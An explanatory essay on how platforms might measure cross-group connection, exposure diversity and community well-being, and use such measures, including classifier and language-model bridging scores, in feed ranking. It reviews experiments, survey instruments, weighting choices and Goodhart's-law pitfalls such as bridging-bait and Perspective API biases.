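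Chetty and colleagues published the figures by postcode and compared them with how much children from poor families later earned. Across counties, the correlation was about 0.65, among the strongest found for upward mobility. They estimated that poor children would earn 20% more on average as adults if they grew up in counties as well connected as those of the average child with richer parents. Other features of local networks, such as how tightly knit they were, had much weaker links to mobility.

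The 20% figure depends on the relationship being causal. Earlier research on families who moved suggests that where a child grows up affects later income, so the pattern isn't only due to which families live where. But a county with many friendships between social classes may also have better schools or more jobs, and those could help poor children whoever their friends are.

Even if the friendships help, a platform might not get the same benefit by recommending new ones. Most friendships in the data formed in schools, workplaces, churches and neighbourhoods, where people had time to get to know each other. If Facebook recommended richer strangers to poorer users, economic connectedness would rise with each accepted request, but few of these new friends would be likely to pass on news of a job or help with a college application.

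Under this formula, losing poorer friends also counts as an improvement. Someone with 39 richer friends out of 100 contributes 0.78. If they lose touch with 20 of their poorer friends, they have 39 out of 80 and contribute 0.98, even though they have made no new friends.

There is some evidence that the ties a platform suggests can have real effects. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Rajkumar and colleagues analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied which new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million people. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ones did. People use LinkedIn to look for work, so this doesn't show that Facebook could improve relations between classes. But a platform could test for such effects in the same way, by randomly varying its recommendations and then measuring incomes, trust or whatever else it hopes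 to improve, instead of counting ties.

A companion paper, *Social capital II*, suggests that a platform's influence might be limited. It attributes about half of the gap between richer and poorer people's shares of rich friends to exposure, meaning that they attend different schools and churches and so rarely meet. More contact alone would not close the other half, which comes from what the paper calls friending bias: poorer people befriend richer people less often than chance would predict, even when they belong to the same groups.

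### Does seeing the other side help?

Exposure diversity applies the same idea to content by measuring how much of what a person sees comes from sources outside their own side. It became popular because people feared that algorithms trap users in filter bubbles, where they see only what they already agree with. Research on face-to-face contact between groups has also found fairly reliable benefits, and exposure is easy to measure because platforms already record what they show to whom.

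The fear that algorithms create filter bubbles has less support than its popularity suggests. *Bridging Systems* notes that several studies looked for such bubbles and did not find them, and in the Twitter audit, engagement ranking showed people more tweets from the other side than a chronological feed did. Interian and colleagues review a study by Flaxman and colleagues of 50,000 American news readers. The articles these readers reached through social media and search engines were more ideologically divided than those they reached by visiting news sites directly, but social media and search were also associated with more exposure to opposing views. These findings can both be true if social media and search carry more partisan material of every kind.

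The best-known test of exposure itself is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), by Bail and colleagues. In late 2017 they surveyed Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Afterwards, Republicans who had followed the liberal account gave more conservative answers to policy questions, by an estimated 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations depending on how much attention they paid to it. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change could have been due to chance.

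This is good evidence that exposure can backfire, but it is narrower than many people assume. The experiment measured opinions on policy, so it doesn't show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. The messages also came largely from prominent partisans, who tend to write for their own supporters, and a month of a neighbour's posts might have had a different effect.

Later experiments have mostly found weaker or more favourable effects. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy randomly offered American Facebook users liberal or conservative news outlets to follow. Those offered outlets from the opposing side became slightly less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions did not measurably change. Casas and colleagues (2022) had people read strongly partisan websites from the other side and found hardly any backlash. In Meta's test, showing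 users less content from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on polarisation.

Less diverse exposure isn't always harmful. In two experiments by Becker and colleagues, covered in the review by Interian and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats answered factual questions on divisive topics, then answered again after seeing the answers of others in their own party. Their answers became more accurate, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together.

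Exposure diversity is a poor measure of how groups get along. Like ordinary modularity, it counts contact but ignores its quality, so a politician's sneer at a policy and a fair explanation of it raise the measure equally. It may still be useful for checking whether a feed hides one side altogether. To improve relations, a platform would also have to look at who speaks for the other side and how.

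A different measure of success could have reversed the best-known result. Bail and colleagues used a survey, but Salloum and colleagues consider what might have happened if researchers had judged a similar experiment by its random walk controversy score. Following accounts on the other side would probably have made participants more active, which could have lowered the score. The researchers would then have concluded that exposure reduced polarisation, even as Republicans moved further to the right.

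## How can the well-being of a community be measured?

The measures so far describe a divide between two or more sides. A platform may also want to measure community well-being, meaning whether people trust each other, feel they belong and are treated fairly. Community well-being can decline even while most members are in a good mood.

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposed that companies measure community well-being, both to judge their own teams and to steer their algorithms. Stray points out that a community can be a town, a trade union or the people in a chat room, and that adding up its members' satisfaction doesn't show how the community is doing. People may also want one thing for themselves and another for those around them, which a survey about only their own use would miss. In a study that the World Happiness Report (2026) describes, many young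 people would have demanded money to stop using Instagram and TikTok, but would also have paid to remove both from their whole community.

Surveys in this area ask about a person's mood, their experiences on a platform or the community around them, and one of these can improve while another gets worse.

### A person's mood

The WHO-5 is a short questionnaire from the World Health Organization. WHO (2024) lists five statements and asks how much of the time each was true over the last two weeks, with six answers from "all of the time" (5 points) to "at no time" (0). Someone might answer like this:

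| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | More than half of the time | 3 |
| "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Less than half of the time | 2 |
| "I have felt active and vigorous" | More than half of the time | 3 |
| "I woke up feeling fresh and rested" | Some of the time | 1 |
| "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me" | Most of the time | 4 |

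WHO-5 score = 4 × (sum of the five answers)

The sum here is 13, so the score is 52 out of 100. A score below 50 suggests poor well-being and is a reason to check for a condition such as depression. If this person had rated any one statement a step lower, the score would be 48.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used the same five statements but lists only five answers, leaving out "less than half of the time". If the survey also left it out, its scores can't be compared with the cut-off of 50, but the experiment's own groups can still be compared fairly with each other.

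The WHO-5 can show whether a change to the feed is making users miserable, but it reveals little about how they treat each other, because none of its statements mentions another person. Someone could score 100 in a town where half the residents are afraid of the other half, and new parents in a very friendly town may score badly because they wake up tired.

### A person's experience on a platform

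The Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,965 American adults for its *Social Media Index* (2023) and has repeated the survey since. For each service they use, people say whether they have had each of four kinds of experience in the past 28 days. Motyl gives the wording of the questions and the results up to January 2025 in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

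| In the past 28 days, on this service, have you… | Latest results |
|---|---|
| "experienced a meaningful connection with others" | Most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging said yes |
| "learned something that was useful or that helped you understand something important" | 50.9% of YouTube users said yes |
| "personally witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively" | X and Facebook had the highest rates |
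| "witnessed or experienced content that you would consider bad for the world" | 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users said yes |

The score for each question is the percentage of a service's users who say yes. A higher score is better for the first two questions and worse for the others.

Only the last question asks users to think about harm to anyone else, and Facebook has asked its own users a similar question. The survey gives misleading, hateful and unnecessarily divisive content as examples. The answers still depend on what respondents value. For example, someone who dislikes a minority group may consider a post defending it bad for the world.

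The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shortened the period to two weeks, asked about Facebook, X and Reddit, and merged the answers into one index. A single index is convenient for an experiment, but it can hide opposite changes. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* reports that fewer Facebook and Instagram users saw content they thought bad for the world, and fewer learned anything useful. Both platforms had been showing less news, which might explain both changes. In a merged index, the two changes would partly cancel out and appear as little change overall.

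Most changes in that report were within the margin of error, and the margins are widest for small platforms. A panel of 1,965 people would include about 300 Reddit users, since 15.5% of American adults use it. If half of them reported some experience, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. For a minority that made up a tenth of those users, it would be about 18 points. The Neely Center records race, education and political affiliation, so it can in principle compare groups, but on a smaller platform it would detect only very large differences.

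Averages also change when people leave. X lost more than a quarter of its adult US users between March 2023 and January 2025, while a growing share of those remaining said they learned something useful there. Motyl suggests the presidential election may explain the increase. Another possible explanation is that people who found X useless were more likely to quit.

### Trust and belonging

Surveys can measure a community's well-being by asking individuals about other people or about their own place among them. The best-known question, from the American General Social Survey, is whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which found that its changed feeds slightly raised trust, used a scale from 0 for the first view to 100 for the second. On that scale, a fall in the average from 60 to 58 would mean that trust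 had risen.

The survey question about whether most people can be trusted doesn't specify who "most people" are. In a divided town, respondents may be thinking of people on their own side, so measured trust could rise while each side grows more suspicious of the other. The World Values Survey also asks separately about trust in neighbours, strangers and people of another religion. A platform concerned with a particular divide should likewise ask about trust in people on the other side of it.

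Questionnaires can measure people's sense of belonging to a community. The Brief Sense of Community Scale, published in 2008, has eight statements about a neighbourhood, two each on whether it meets people's needs, whether they feel like members, whether they have influence there, and whether they feel a bond with the others. People rate each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and researchers average the ratings. A forum could use the questionnaire by replacing "neighbourhood" with its own name.

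A forum where people meet to insult immigrants might score very well on belonging, because its members may feel at home, influential and close to each other. The people they harm aren't members, so the score leaves them out. According to Stray, every definition of a community is a choice about who counts, and he advises making that choice explicit before changing anything. He gives the example of a navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street, where the residents have to live with the traffic even if they don't use the app.

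Reciprocity, or whether help goes both ways, is easier to observe. A platform could take all pairs of members in which at least one has helped the other, and calculate the share in which both have. If there are 200 such pairs and the help was mutual in 50, reciprocity is 25%. Reciprocity can be low even in a community that is doing well. On a forum for people with a rare illness, for example, experienced patients help newcomers who can't yet offer them much. It may be better to count how many people who received help went on to help anyone.

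### How members see their moderators

Fair treatment on a forum depends largely on its moderators. Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators set rules and remove posts. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, measured what members thought of them without sending out a new survey. They worked in four steps:

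1. A keyword search found posts and comments containing "mod" or "moderator", leaving out anything by the moderators themselves.
2. A language model removed other uses of "mod", such as modifications to video games.
3. A second model labelled each item as positive, neutral or negative about the moderators, and set aside remarks about other communities' moderators.
4. For each subreddit, the researchers calculated the percentage of items with each label.

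This produced 1.89 million posts and comments from 8,477 subreddits over 18 months. About 9% were positive and 40% negative. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) used the same method to study how these views relate to communities' rules. It found that the average shares across Reddit hardly changed over time, at 11% positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative.

To see whether the measure was related to a community's health, Weld and colleagues compared it with a survey in which members of 2,151 subreddits rated nine aspects of their community, such as safety and quality of content, on an 11-point scale. In the quarter of subreddits that members found most trustworthy, talk about moderators contained 34% more positive and 22% less negative language. The measure agrees with the survey well enough to serve as a rough warning sign, but people may also blame moderators for problems they didn't cause, such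 as dull posts.

Comparisons between communities need care. Members of very small subreddits spoke of their moderators far more positively than members of huge ones. Removing more content was associated with more negative comments in most types of communities, but with fewer in communities that share news. A platform that ranked all its forums by how positively members speak of their moderators would mostly reward small hobby groups.

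The measure also doesn't separate fair moderation from popular moderation. If moderators are lenient with the majority and harsh with a minority, most comments about them could be favourable. Weld and colleagues tried to identify complaints about bias in particular, but their model wasn't accurate enough. Even the general labels were right only 72% of the time, compared with 89% for human annotators. These errors are a bigger problem in a subreddit with twelve comments than in one with thousands, where they partly average out.

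The researchers kept only subreddits with at least one positive, one neutral and one negative item, which left 5,282. This rule removes subreddits with too little data, but also any where nobody criticized the moderators. People banned from a subreddit also can't comment there, although they may have the most to say about whether its moderators are fair.

### Building an index

No single question covers trust, belonging, reciprocity and fair treatment, so measures of community well-being usually combine several components:

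index = Σ (weight × standardised component)

Researchers first reverse any component for which a high number is bad, such as the trust question on its 100-point scale, and then standardise all the components as in the polarisation index above.

The components of a well-being measure depend on who chooses them. Stray gives the example of the Better Life Index, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses to compare its members. It has 23 indicators in 11 areas of life, from rooms per person to voter turnout. Only one of them, the quality of people's support network, comes under "community". The list makes sense for governments, but it includes things a feed won't change, such as the number of rooms people have.

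In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) started from four existing lists of values and risks, then asked roughly 40 people from companies, universities and civil society how much each value mattered for a particular type of system. Users may have different priorities. In *Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-Being-aware Recommendation Algorithms*, Ognibene, Wilkens and colleagues (2021) describe a school project in which adolescents made 168 drawings of their ideal social media. The main themes were addictive features, openness about how companies make money, and control over privacy, none of which would be covered by an index built only from trust and belonging.

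Even a carefully chosen measure can include a question that doesn't belong. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's registered plan mistakenly added a question about friends in the other party to its measure of general trust. The researchers reported the results with and without that question, and the conclusion was the same. If they had reported only the planned measure, readers couldn't have known whether general trust had changed or only comfort with the other party.

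Weights are hard to choose because even "equal weights" can mean different things, and the choice can change how two places rank. If the 23 OECD indicators count equally, the support network gets 1/23 of the total weight, or about 4%, and housing, which has three indicators, gets about 13%. If the 11 areas count equally, the support network and housing each get 1/11, or about 9%.

Stray suggests involving the people affected and describes a project that did so. A charity that delivers donated food needed to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Drivers' travel time, the time since the last donation and neighbourhood poverty could favour different recipients, so the researchers built a model of each stakeholder's preferred trade-offs. For each donation, every model ranked the options and a voting rule picked the recipient, so nobody had to agree on one set of weights. Stray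 considers a similar approach on a large commercial platform a matter for future research.

A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose one community scores 0.9 for belonging and 0.1 for fair treatment, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both average 0.5, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The United Nations has used a geometric mean to combine the parts of its Human Development Index since 2010. A platform that considers fair treatment essential has good reason to do the same or to set a minimum score for it.

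### A metric computed from the feed

Surveys are too slow and too sparse to guide a ranking from hour to hour. Ognibene and colleagues therefore proposed a collective well-being metric that software could estimate continuously. They designed it for groups of teenage students whose teachers help to run a companion to their social media. They took their starting points from research on public health, including connectedness (supportive relationships that go both ways), contribution to the community, and a sense of opportunity. For each aspect that a community cares about, such as racism or body image, the software would calculate three scores:

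- Content shared: how good or harmful a user's own posts are.
- Content exposure: how good or harmful the posts they see are.
- Contact creation: how good or harmful a new connection is likely to be, judging by what both people share and see.

A score based on what people post and one based on what they see make up for each other's weaknesses. Posts may reveal how people are doing, but often only some time after something has upset them, and some people rarely post. Data on what people see is available immediately, but they see so much that it is hard to tell which items affected them. Both scores depend on classifiers that make mistakes.

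To get a single number, the platform would have to combine the scores across aspects, time and users. Ognibene and colleagues leave the exact formula open and explain why obvious ones fail. For example, a weighted sum treats more of something as always better or always worse. Contact between people with opposite opinions may end in a fight, and contact only between people who agree may create an echo chamber. A community may want something in between, but a weighted sum can't give the middle the highest score.

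Averaging over users causes another problem. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, three share extremely hateful posts, which score −10 each, and everyone else scores zero. In another group of 100, 50 people share clips from mildly violent action films, which score −1 each, and everyone else scores zero. The averages are −0.3 and −0.5, so the group with the hateful posts has the higher score.

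Using the lowest score instead of the average would put the groups in the right order. But the lowest score may belong to someone whose troubles the platform can't affect, such as a recent death in the family, and the platform could devote all its effort to that person. Ognibene and colleagues don't settle on a rule. They expect teachers to step in where the software gets things wrong, but a platform with a billion users has no equivalent of a teacher who knows everyone in the class.

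### When most people gain and a minority loses

The choice between an average and a minimum matters most when a change helps one group and hurts another. Suppose a platform changes its feed, and well-being on a 100-point scale such as the WHO-5 rises from 62 to 66 for 90% of users but falls from 50 to 40 for the other 10%. The table compares this outcome with the starting point and two other outcomes.

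| | Majority | Minority | Mean of all users | Gap | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 62 | 50 | 60.8 | 12 | 50 |
| Majority gains, minority loses | 66 | 40 | 63.4 | 26 | 40 |
| Majority drops to the minority's level | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Minority loses, then leaves the platform | 66 | none left | 66 | none | 66 |

In the second row, the mean rises by 2.6 points, so a company that looks only at the mean will launch the change, even though the gap more than doubles and the worst-off group loses ten points. The majority's four-point gain equals one step up on one WHO-5 statement, so its typical member is cheerful or rested a little more often. The minority's average falls from the cut-off for poor well-being to well below it.

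The gap can also mislead. In the third row, it closes completely because the majority's score falls by 12 points, and nobody gains. The worst-off group's score doesn't rise in this case, but it doesn't reflect the majority's loss either. Reporting each group's score alongside the mean and the gap takes no extra work and avoids both mistakes.

If the platform needs one number, it has to decide how much each group counts. The average rises by 2.6 points if every user has the same weight, but falls from 56 to 53 if each group has the same weight. The change counts as an improvement only if the minority's weight is below 4/14, or about 29%. Choosing the weights is a judgement about fairness that the company can't settle by collecting more data, and it would do better to choose them before seeing the results.

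The last row is the most worrying because every measure improves once the harmed users have left and the survey no longer reaches them. A platform can guard against this by following everyone who was there at the start, including those who quit, and by reporting a group as missing instead of leaving it out of the average.

A change in the mix of users can also hide progress. Suppose the majority's average score rises from 60 to 61 and the minority's from 40 to 41. If the minority also grows from 10% to 20% of users, the overall mean falls from 58 to 57. Stray warns that the direction of an effect can depend on how finely one divides the population. Even within a minority whose average drops from 50 to 40, some members may have lost 20 points and others nothing.

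A survey of a whole community may include too few members of a minority to measure shifts in their answers precisely. Suppose 1,000 people answer before the change and a different 1,000 answer after it, with 100 from the minority each time and a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error for the shift in the average score would be about 5.5 points for the minority and less than two for the majority. The survey would detect a ten-point fall in the minority's average but could easily miss a four-point fall. As in surveys of hostility, the remedy is to recruit extra members of the minority.

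### What the platform can see

Logs, surveys and life offline each hold part of the information.

| | What a platform can log | What it has to ask | What happens out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Very little | Whether people think others can be trusted | Whether neighbours lend each other tools |
| Belonging | Who posts, returns or leaves | Whether members feel they belong | Whom people invite to a wedding |
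| Reciprocity | Who answers whose questions | Whether people feel they could ask for help | Lifts to hospital and help with childcare |
| Fair treatment | Removals, bans and appeals | Whether members think the rules apply equally | People who never join because of what they have heard |

Logs are most useful for measuring fair treatment. A platform could use them to compare how often moderators remove each group's posts and how often each group's appeals succeed, which no survey of opinions can show. Logs are almost useless for measuring trust because, like the network ties above, they don't show whether two people get on.

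The IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, recommends measuring a system's effect on well-being by comparing people who use it with people who don't, before and after the system changes. Stray considered this promising in 2020 but knew of no published example. The comparison works well for effects limited to the user, such as lost sleep, but less well for hostility, which also affects other people. If a feed makes its users ruder to their neighbours, well-being may fall by two points among both the users and the neighbours who don't use it, and the comparison will show no difference. Comparing whole towns that received the new feed with towns that didn't would measure this effect better, provided the survey included residents who had never opened the app.

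## How can these measures guide a ranking, and what goes wrong when they become targets?

Feelings between groups change over months, and researchers can survey people only occasionally, but a platform has to score every post as soon as the user opens the app. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, participants saw about 196 million posts and comments over six months and received three full surveys. The server had half a second to re-order each batch of posts. A platform therefore has to find a faster measure to stand in for the slow outcome, or use the slow outcome only for decisions that can wait.

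### Signals, metrics and limits

Suppose a platform wants the supporters of two parties to feel less hostile towards each other. It could use a measure in any of these ways:

| Use | What gets a number | When the platform needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | One post | Every time a feed loads | A classifier's estimate of how respectful the post is |
| Metric for choosing between designs | A whole version of the feed | After a test lasting weeks or months | Average warmth towards the other party under the old ranking and the new one |
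| Limit | A whole version of the feed | Before launch, and at intervals afterwards | No launch if that warmth falls by more than half a degree |

A ranking signal has to be easy to collect and available immediately, so it is usually only a rough estimate of the outcome. The platform uses a metric to check whether ranking by that signal did any good, so the metric has to be valid, though it can be slow.

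A limit puts less pressure on a measure than a target does, since a team gains nothing by doing better than the limit requires. But a limit works only if the survey can detect when it has been broken. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a thermometer survey of 200 people per group usually misses a two-degree fall in warmth, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would usually allow it. It would be safer to make the team show that warmth has not fallen by more than half a degree, but a margin of error that small requires about 12,000 answers per group. Small losses can also add up. Ten launches that each lowered warmth by 0.4 degrees would all stay within the limit, but together they would lower it by four degrees.

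### Predicting survey answers

A platform can ask some users about some posts, train a model on their answers and use the model to estimate what everyone else would say. *Bridging Systems* suggests using these predicted answers as signals, so they could enter the value model alongside the predicted chance of a like.

This works best when a question is about a single post, as in the Twitter audit, where people said how each tweet made them feel about the other side. An ordinary thermometer question is harder to use because the answer could reflect anything the person has seen lately. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day on X. If ten hostile posts together lowered warmth by one degree, a model would have to detect an effect of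 a tenth of a degree per post in answers that vary by 20 degrees. That might be possible with millions of answers, but not with thousands.

The model's predictions could also reflect who sees a post rather than the post's effect. Feeds show hostile posts mostly to people who have engaged with such posts before, and those people may already have disliked the other party. A model trained on their answers would predict low warmth after a hostile post even if the post had no effect. *Bridging Systems* distinguishes causal signals, which are known to contribute to better relations, from heuristic signals, which are only thought to, and says most signals will probably be heuristic. A platform could get closer to a causal signal by randomly withholding some posts before asking the question.

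### Short-term stand-ins

Another option is to replace the slow outcome with a quick one that moves in the same direction, such as a person's mood or warmth while scrolling. A good substitute has to predict how a change to the feed will affect the slow outcome, not just correlate with it. Experiments that measure both outcomes can test this.

Piccardi and colleagues measured people's feelings over ten days, using a slider in the feed and a survey afterwards. When they moved hostile political posts down, warmth towards the other party rose by 3.2 degrees on the slider and 2.1 in the later survey. When they added such posts, it fell by 2.6 and 2.5 degrees. Anger in the feed also changed, by about five points out of 100 in each direction, but they found no significant effect on emotions in the later survey. On this evidence, warmth in the feed is a plausible stand-in for warmth a few days later,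 but anger in the feed is a poor guide to how people will later say they felt. Neither comparison covers months.

A stand-in measure also needs enough answers to give a precise estimate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 2,721 answers to its in-feed thermometer, and its estimate of the effect had a margin of error of about 0.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That equals about nine degrees on the usual 0-to-100 scale, several times larger than the effects Piccardi and colleagues found.

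### Classifiers that read the text

Most experiments so far have used signals based on a post's words, which are available as soon as someone publishes it. The best-known source is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging attributes" such as curiosity and compassion.

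Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, describe how Jigsaw trained early versions of its models for scoring comments. Between three and ten people read each comment and marked whether it had a certain attribute. If six out of ten thought a comment was constructive, its label was 0.6. Jigsaw then adjusted a version of PaLM 2, one of Google's language models, to predict these labels from the text. A score of 0.8 for curiosity is supposed to mean that a reader has an 80% chance of seeing the comment as curious.

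Part of the training data came from a smaller group of seven raters in the United States. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes how they labelled 11,973 comments for attributes such as alienation, compassion and moral outrage. Researchers met with them repeatedly to refine the definitions, instead of sending the work to an anonymous crowd. These discussions can help raters apply a difficult concept consistently, but all seven may still misread a community's way of speaking in the same way.

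The Prosocial Ranking Challenge turned the attributes into one number per post:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

- Bridging is the average of reasoning, personal story, affinity (mentioning shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Persuasion is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a third number, which is itself the average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The researchers merged these last three because their scores were strongly correlated.
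- Toxicity is the average of toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat.

Here is how the formula might treat a short question and an angry first-hand account of a police beating, using invented scores:

| | "What did you mean by that?" | Account of the beating |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0.40 |
| Toxicity | 0 | 0.20 |
| Score | 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.15 |

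The account has more than twice the question's bridging score because it tells a personal story and shows compassion, but it ranks lower because its writer is outraged. Kreiss and McGregor's objection to ranking moral emotion lower applies to this formula.

The original plan included a seventh positive attribute, nuance. The researchers removed it because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise long comments, which they blame on poor training data. The usual accuracy test, which measures how often a classifier scores a comment with the attribute above one without it, had not revealed the problem. The nuance classifier was right 88% of the time, slightly better than the curiosity and reasoning classifiers, at 87%. Presumably the nuanced comments in the test data were also the long ones. Saltz and colleagues had a related problem when ranking by constructiveness. The top comments were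 typically the longest, and some readers found them exhausting.

The value of an attribute also depends on the article's subject. Saltz and colleagues showed 460 news readers comments on a political essay and a restaurant guide. Readers found the comments chosen for curiosity informative on the political essay, but complained that nobody was giving any information in those on the restaurant guide.

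Toxicity scores have a longer record, and it is worrying. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It has tended to give high scores to African-American English, to slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself and, in early versions, to the sentence "I am a gay man". It has often missed hatred expressed politely or by implication. In one test it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A feed that demotes posts with high toxicity scores could therefore push down posts by the minorities it was supposed to protect and leave politely worded contempt for them near the top. In a lecture on *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Ceren Budak, one of its researchers, listed reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties.

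Anyone who wanted to copy the formula would also need a new classifier. Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and is not directly helping users move to another service.

### Language models as raters

General-purpose language models can rate posts from written instructions, without thousands of labelled examples. Piccardi and colleagues used one to look for eight things in political posts:

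- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post's score is the number of these it expresses, from 0 to 8, and the system treated posts scoring at least 4 as polarising. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds met that threshold, or 10.6% of everything they saw. In earlier work, the model's ratings agreed with those of trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

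Counting is simple, but it treats all eight factors as equally serious. A post that only calls for violence against the other party scores 1 and keeps its position, while a post that combines four milder factors moves down. Someone who calls for violence will probably express animosity and distrust as well, but a platform might still want a separate rule for violence. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the factors differ in their effects. Posts showing partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased treatment of facts predicted colder feelings towards the other party, but the researchers did not find this for the other five.

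The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a language model differently, to estimate diverse approval without waiting for votes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. The lower rating became the bridging score, as in Remesh's rule for groups. A post rated 5 for one party and 2 for the other scored 2 and failed, while a post rated 3 for both passed. Because a large model can't rate a whole feed in half a second, the system collected and rated posts in advance. When a user opened the feed, a smaller, faster model only had to find the political posts to replace.

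That smaller model agreed with human labels on 89% of the test tweets, but the researchers did not systematically validate the bridging ratings. This gap matters because the larger model was predicting how two imaginary people would react, and it could have relied on stereotypes about them. The word "engaging" in the instructions also brings back some of what the score was meant to replace. A platform could check the ratings fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred Republicans and Democrats to rate the same posts.

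### Choosing the weight

Once a post has a bridging score, the platform can add it to the value model. With likes as the only form of engagement, the formula is:

score = probability of a like + *w* × bridging score

Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a bridging score of 0.2. Post B has a 0.07 probability of a like and a bridging score of 0.8.

| Weight *w* | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
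|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11 | Tie |
| 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15 | B |

B wins when 0.07 + 0.8*w* is greater than 0.10 + 0.2*w*. This simplifies to 0.6*w* > 0.03, or a weight above 0.05.

The bridging weight, *w*, sets how many likes the platform will give up for a higher bridging score. Showing B instead of A loses 30 likes per 1,000 views, and at a weight of 0.05, the platform treats 0.6 points of bridging score as equal to that loss. The effect of a given weight depends on how the other parts of the score are scaled. If a like had a weight of 0.5, as on X in August 2026, B would overtake A at a bridging weight of 0.025. At a very high bridging weight, likes would hardly count. With *w* at 1, a post that scores 0.9 for bridging and has a 1% chance of a like would beat one that scores 0.8 and has a 10% chance.

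The formula doesn't determine the right weight, so a platform would have to try several, each on a random group of users, and compare both engagement and survey answers. The survey answers are a metric the platform uses to choose the weight, which the feed then applies to a signal when ranking every post. The best weight may also change once writers notice it. *Bridging Systems* lists as an open question how much bridging behaviour a higher weight would produce.

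### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A bridging score may be a fair guide to which posts help groups get along, as long as nobody ranks by it. Once a feed ranks by the score, it selects the highest-scoring posts from thousands, and some of those will have scored high for other reasons.

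Harmless but empty posts can score well on these measures. *Bridging Systems* gives the example of puppy videos, which people on all sides like but which do nothing for political discussion. Text classifiers could likewise give a post about adopting an old dog, ending with a question about readers' own dogs, high scores for personal story, compassion and curiosity. In its diverse-approval feed, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge replaced political posts only with other political posts and kept them to at least 15% of the feed. Another of its rankings filtered out posts that a language model classified as frivolous. These rules keep out puppy videos but might still let through political posts with little substance, such as a senator's holiday greetings.

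Writers may also learn to produce posts that the classifier scores highly, which *Bridging Systems* calls "bridging-bait". In Jigsaw's formula, each positive attribute has a weight of 1/6 and each toxicity attribute a weight of −1/8. If an insulting post gets 0.8 for both toxicity and insult, it loses 0.2 points. Its writer could add an anecdote and a polite question, raise personal story and curiosity by 0.6 each, and regain the 0.2 points without removing the insult. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, so an even easier method would be to put the insult after that point, where it would not lower the score.

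Imitation can be good. If the prospect of more readers led politicians to give reasons and stop insulting their opponents, the target would be working. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts this kind of change if platforms adopt such rankings widely. Neither this prediction nor the worry about bait has been properly tested, because the experiment changed the feeds of fewer than 7,000 people, far too few for writers to notice or adapt to. A signal that works well in such an experiment could still fail when everyone has a reason to exploit it, as attempts to manipulate Community Notes suggest.

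### When the classifier or the audience changes

A measure can also improve when the content it scores hasn't changed. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of text fragments for testing language models. Around 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. A platform that tracked toxicity in its feed across such an update might have concluded that the feed had become less toxic.

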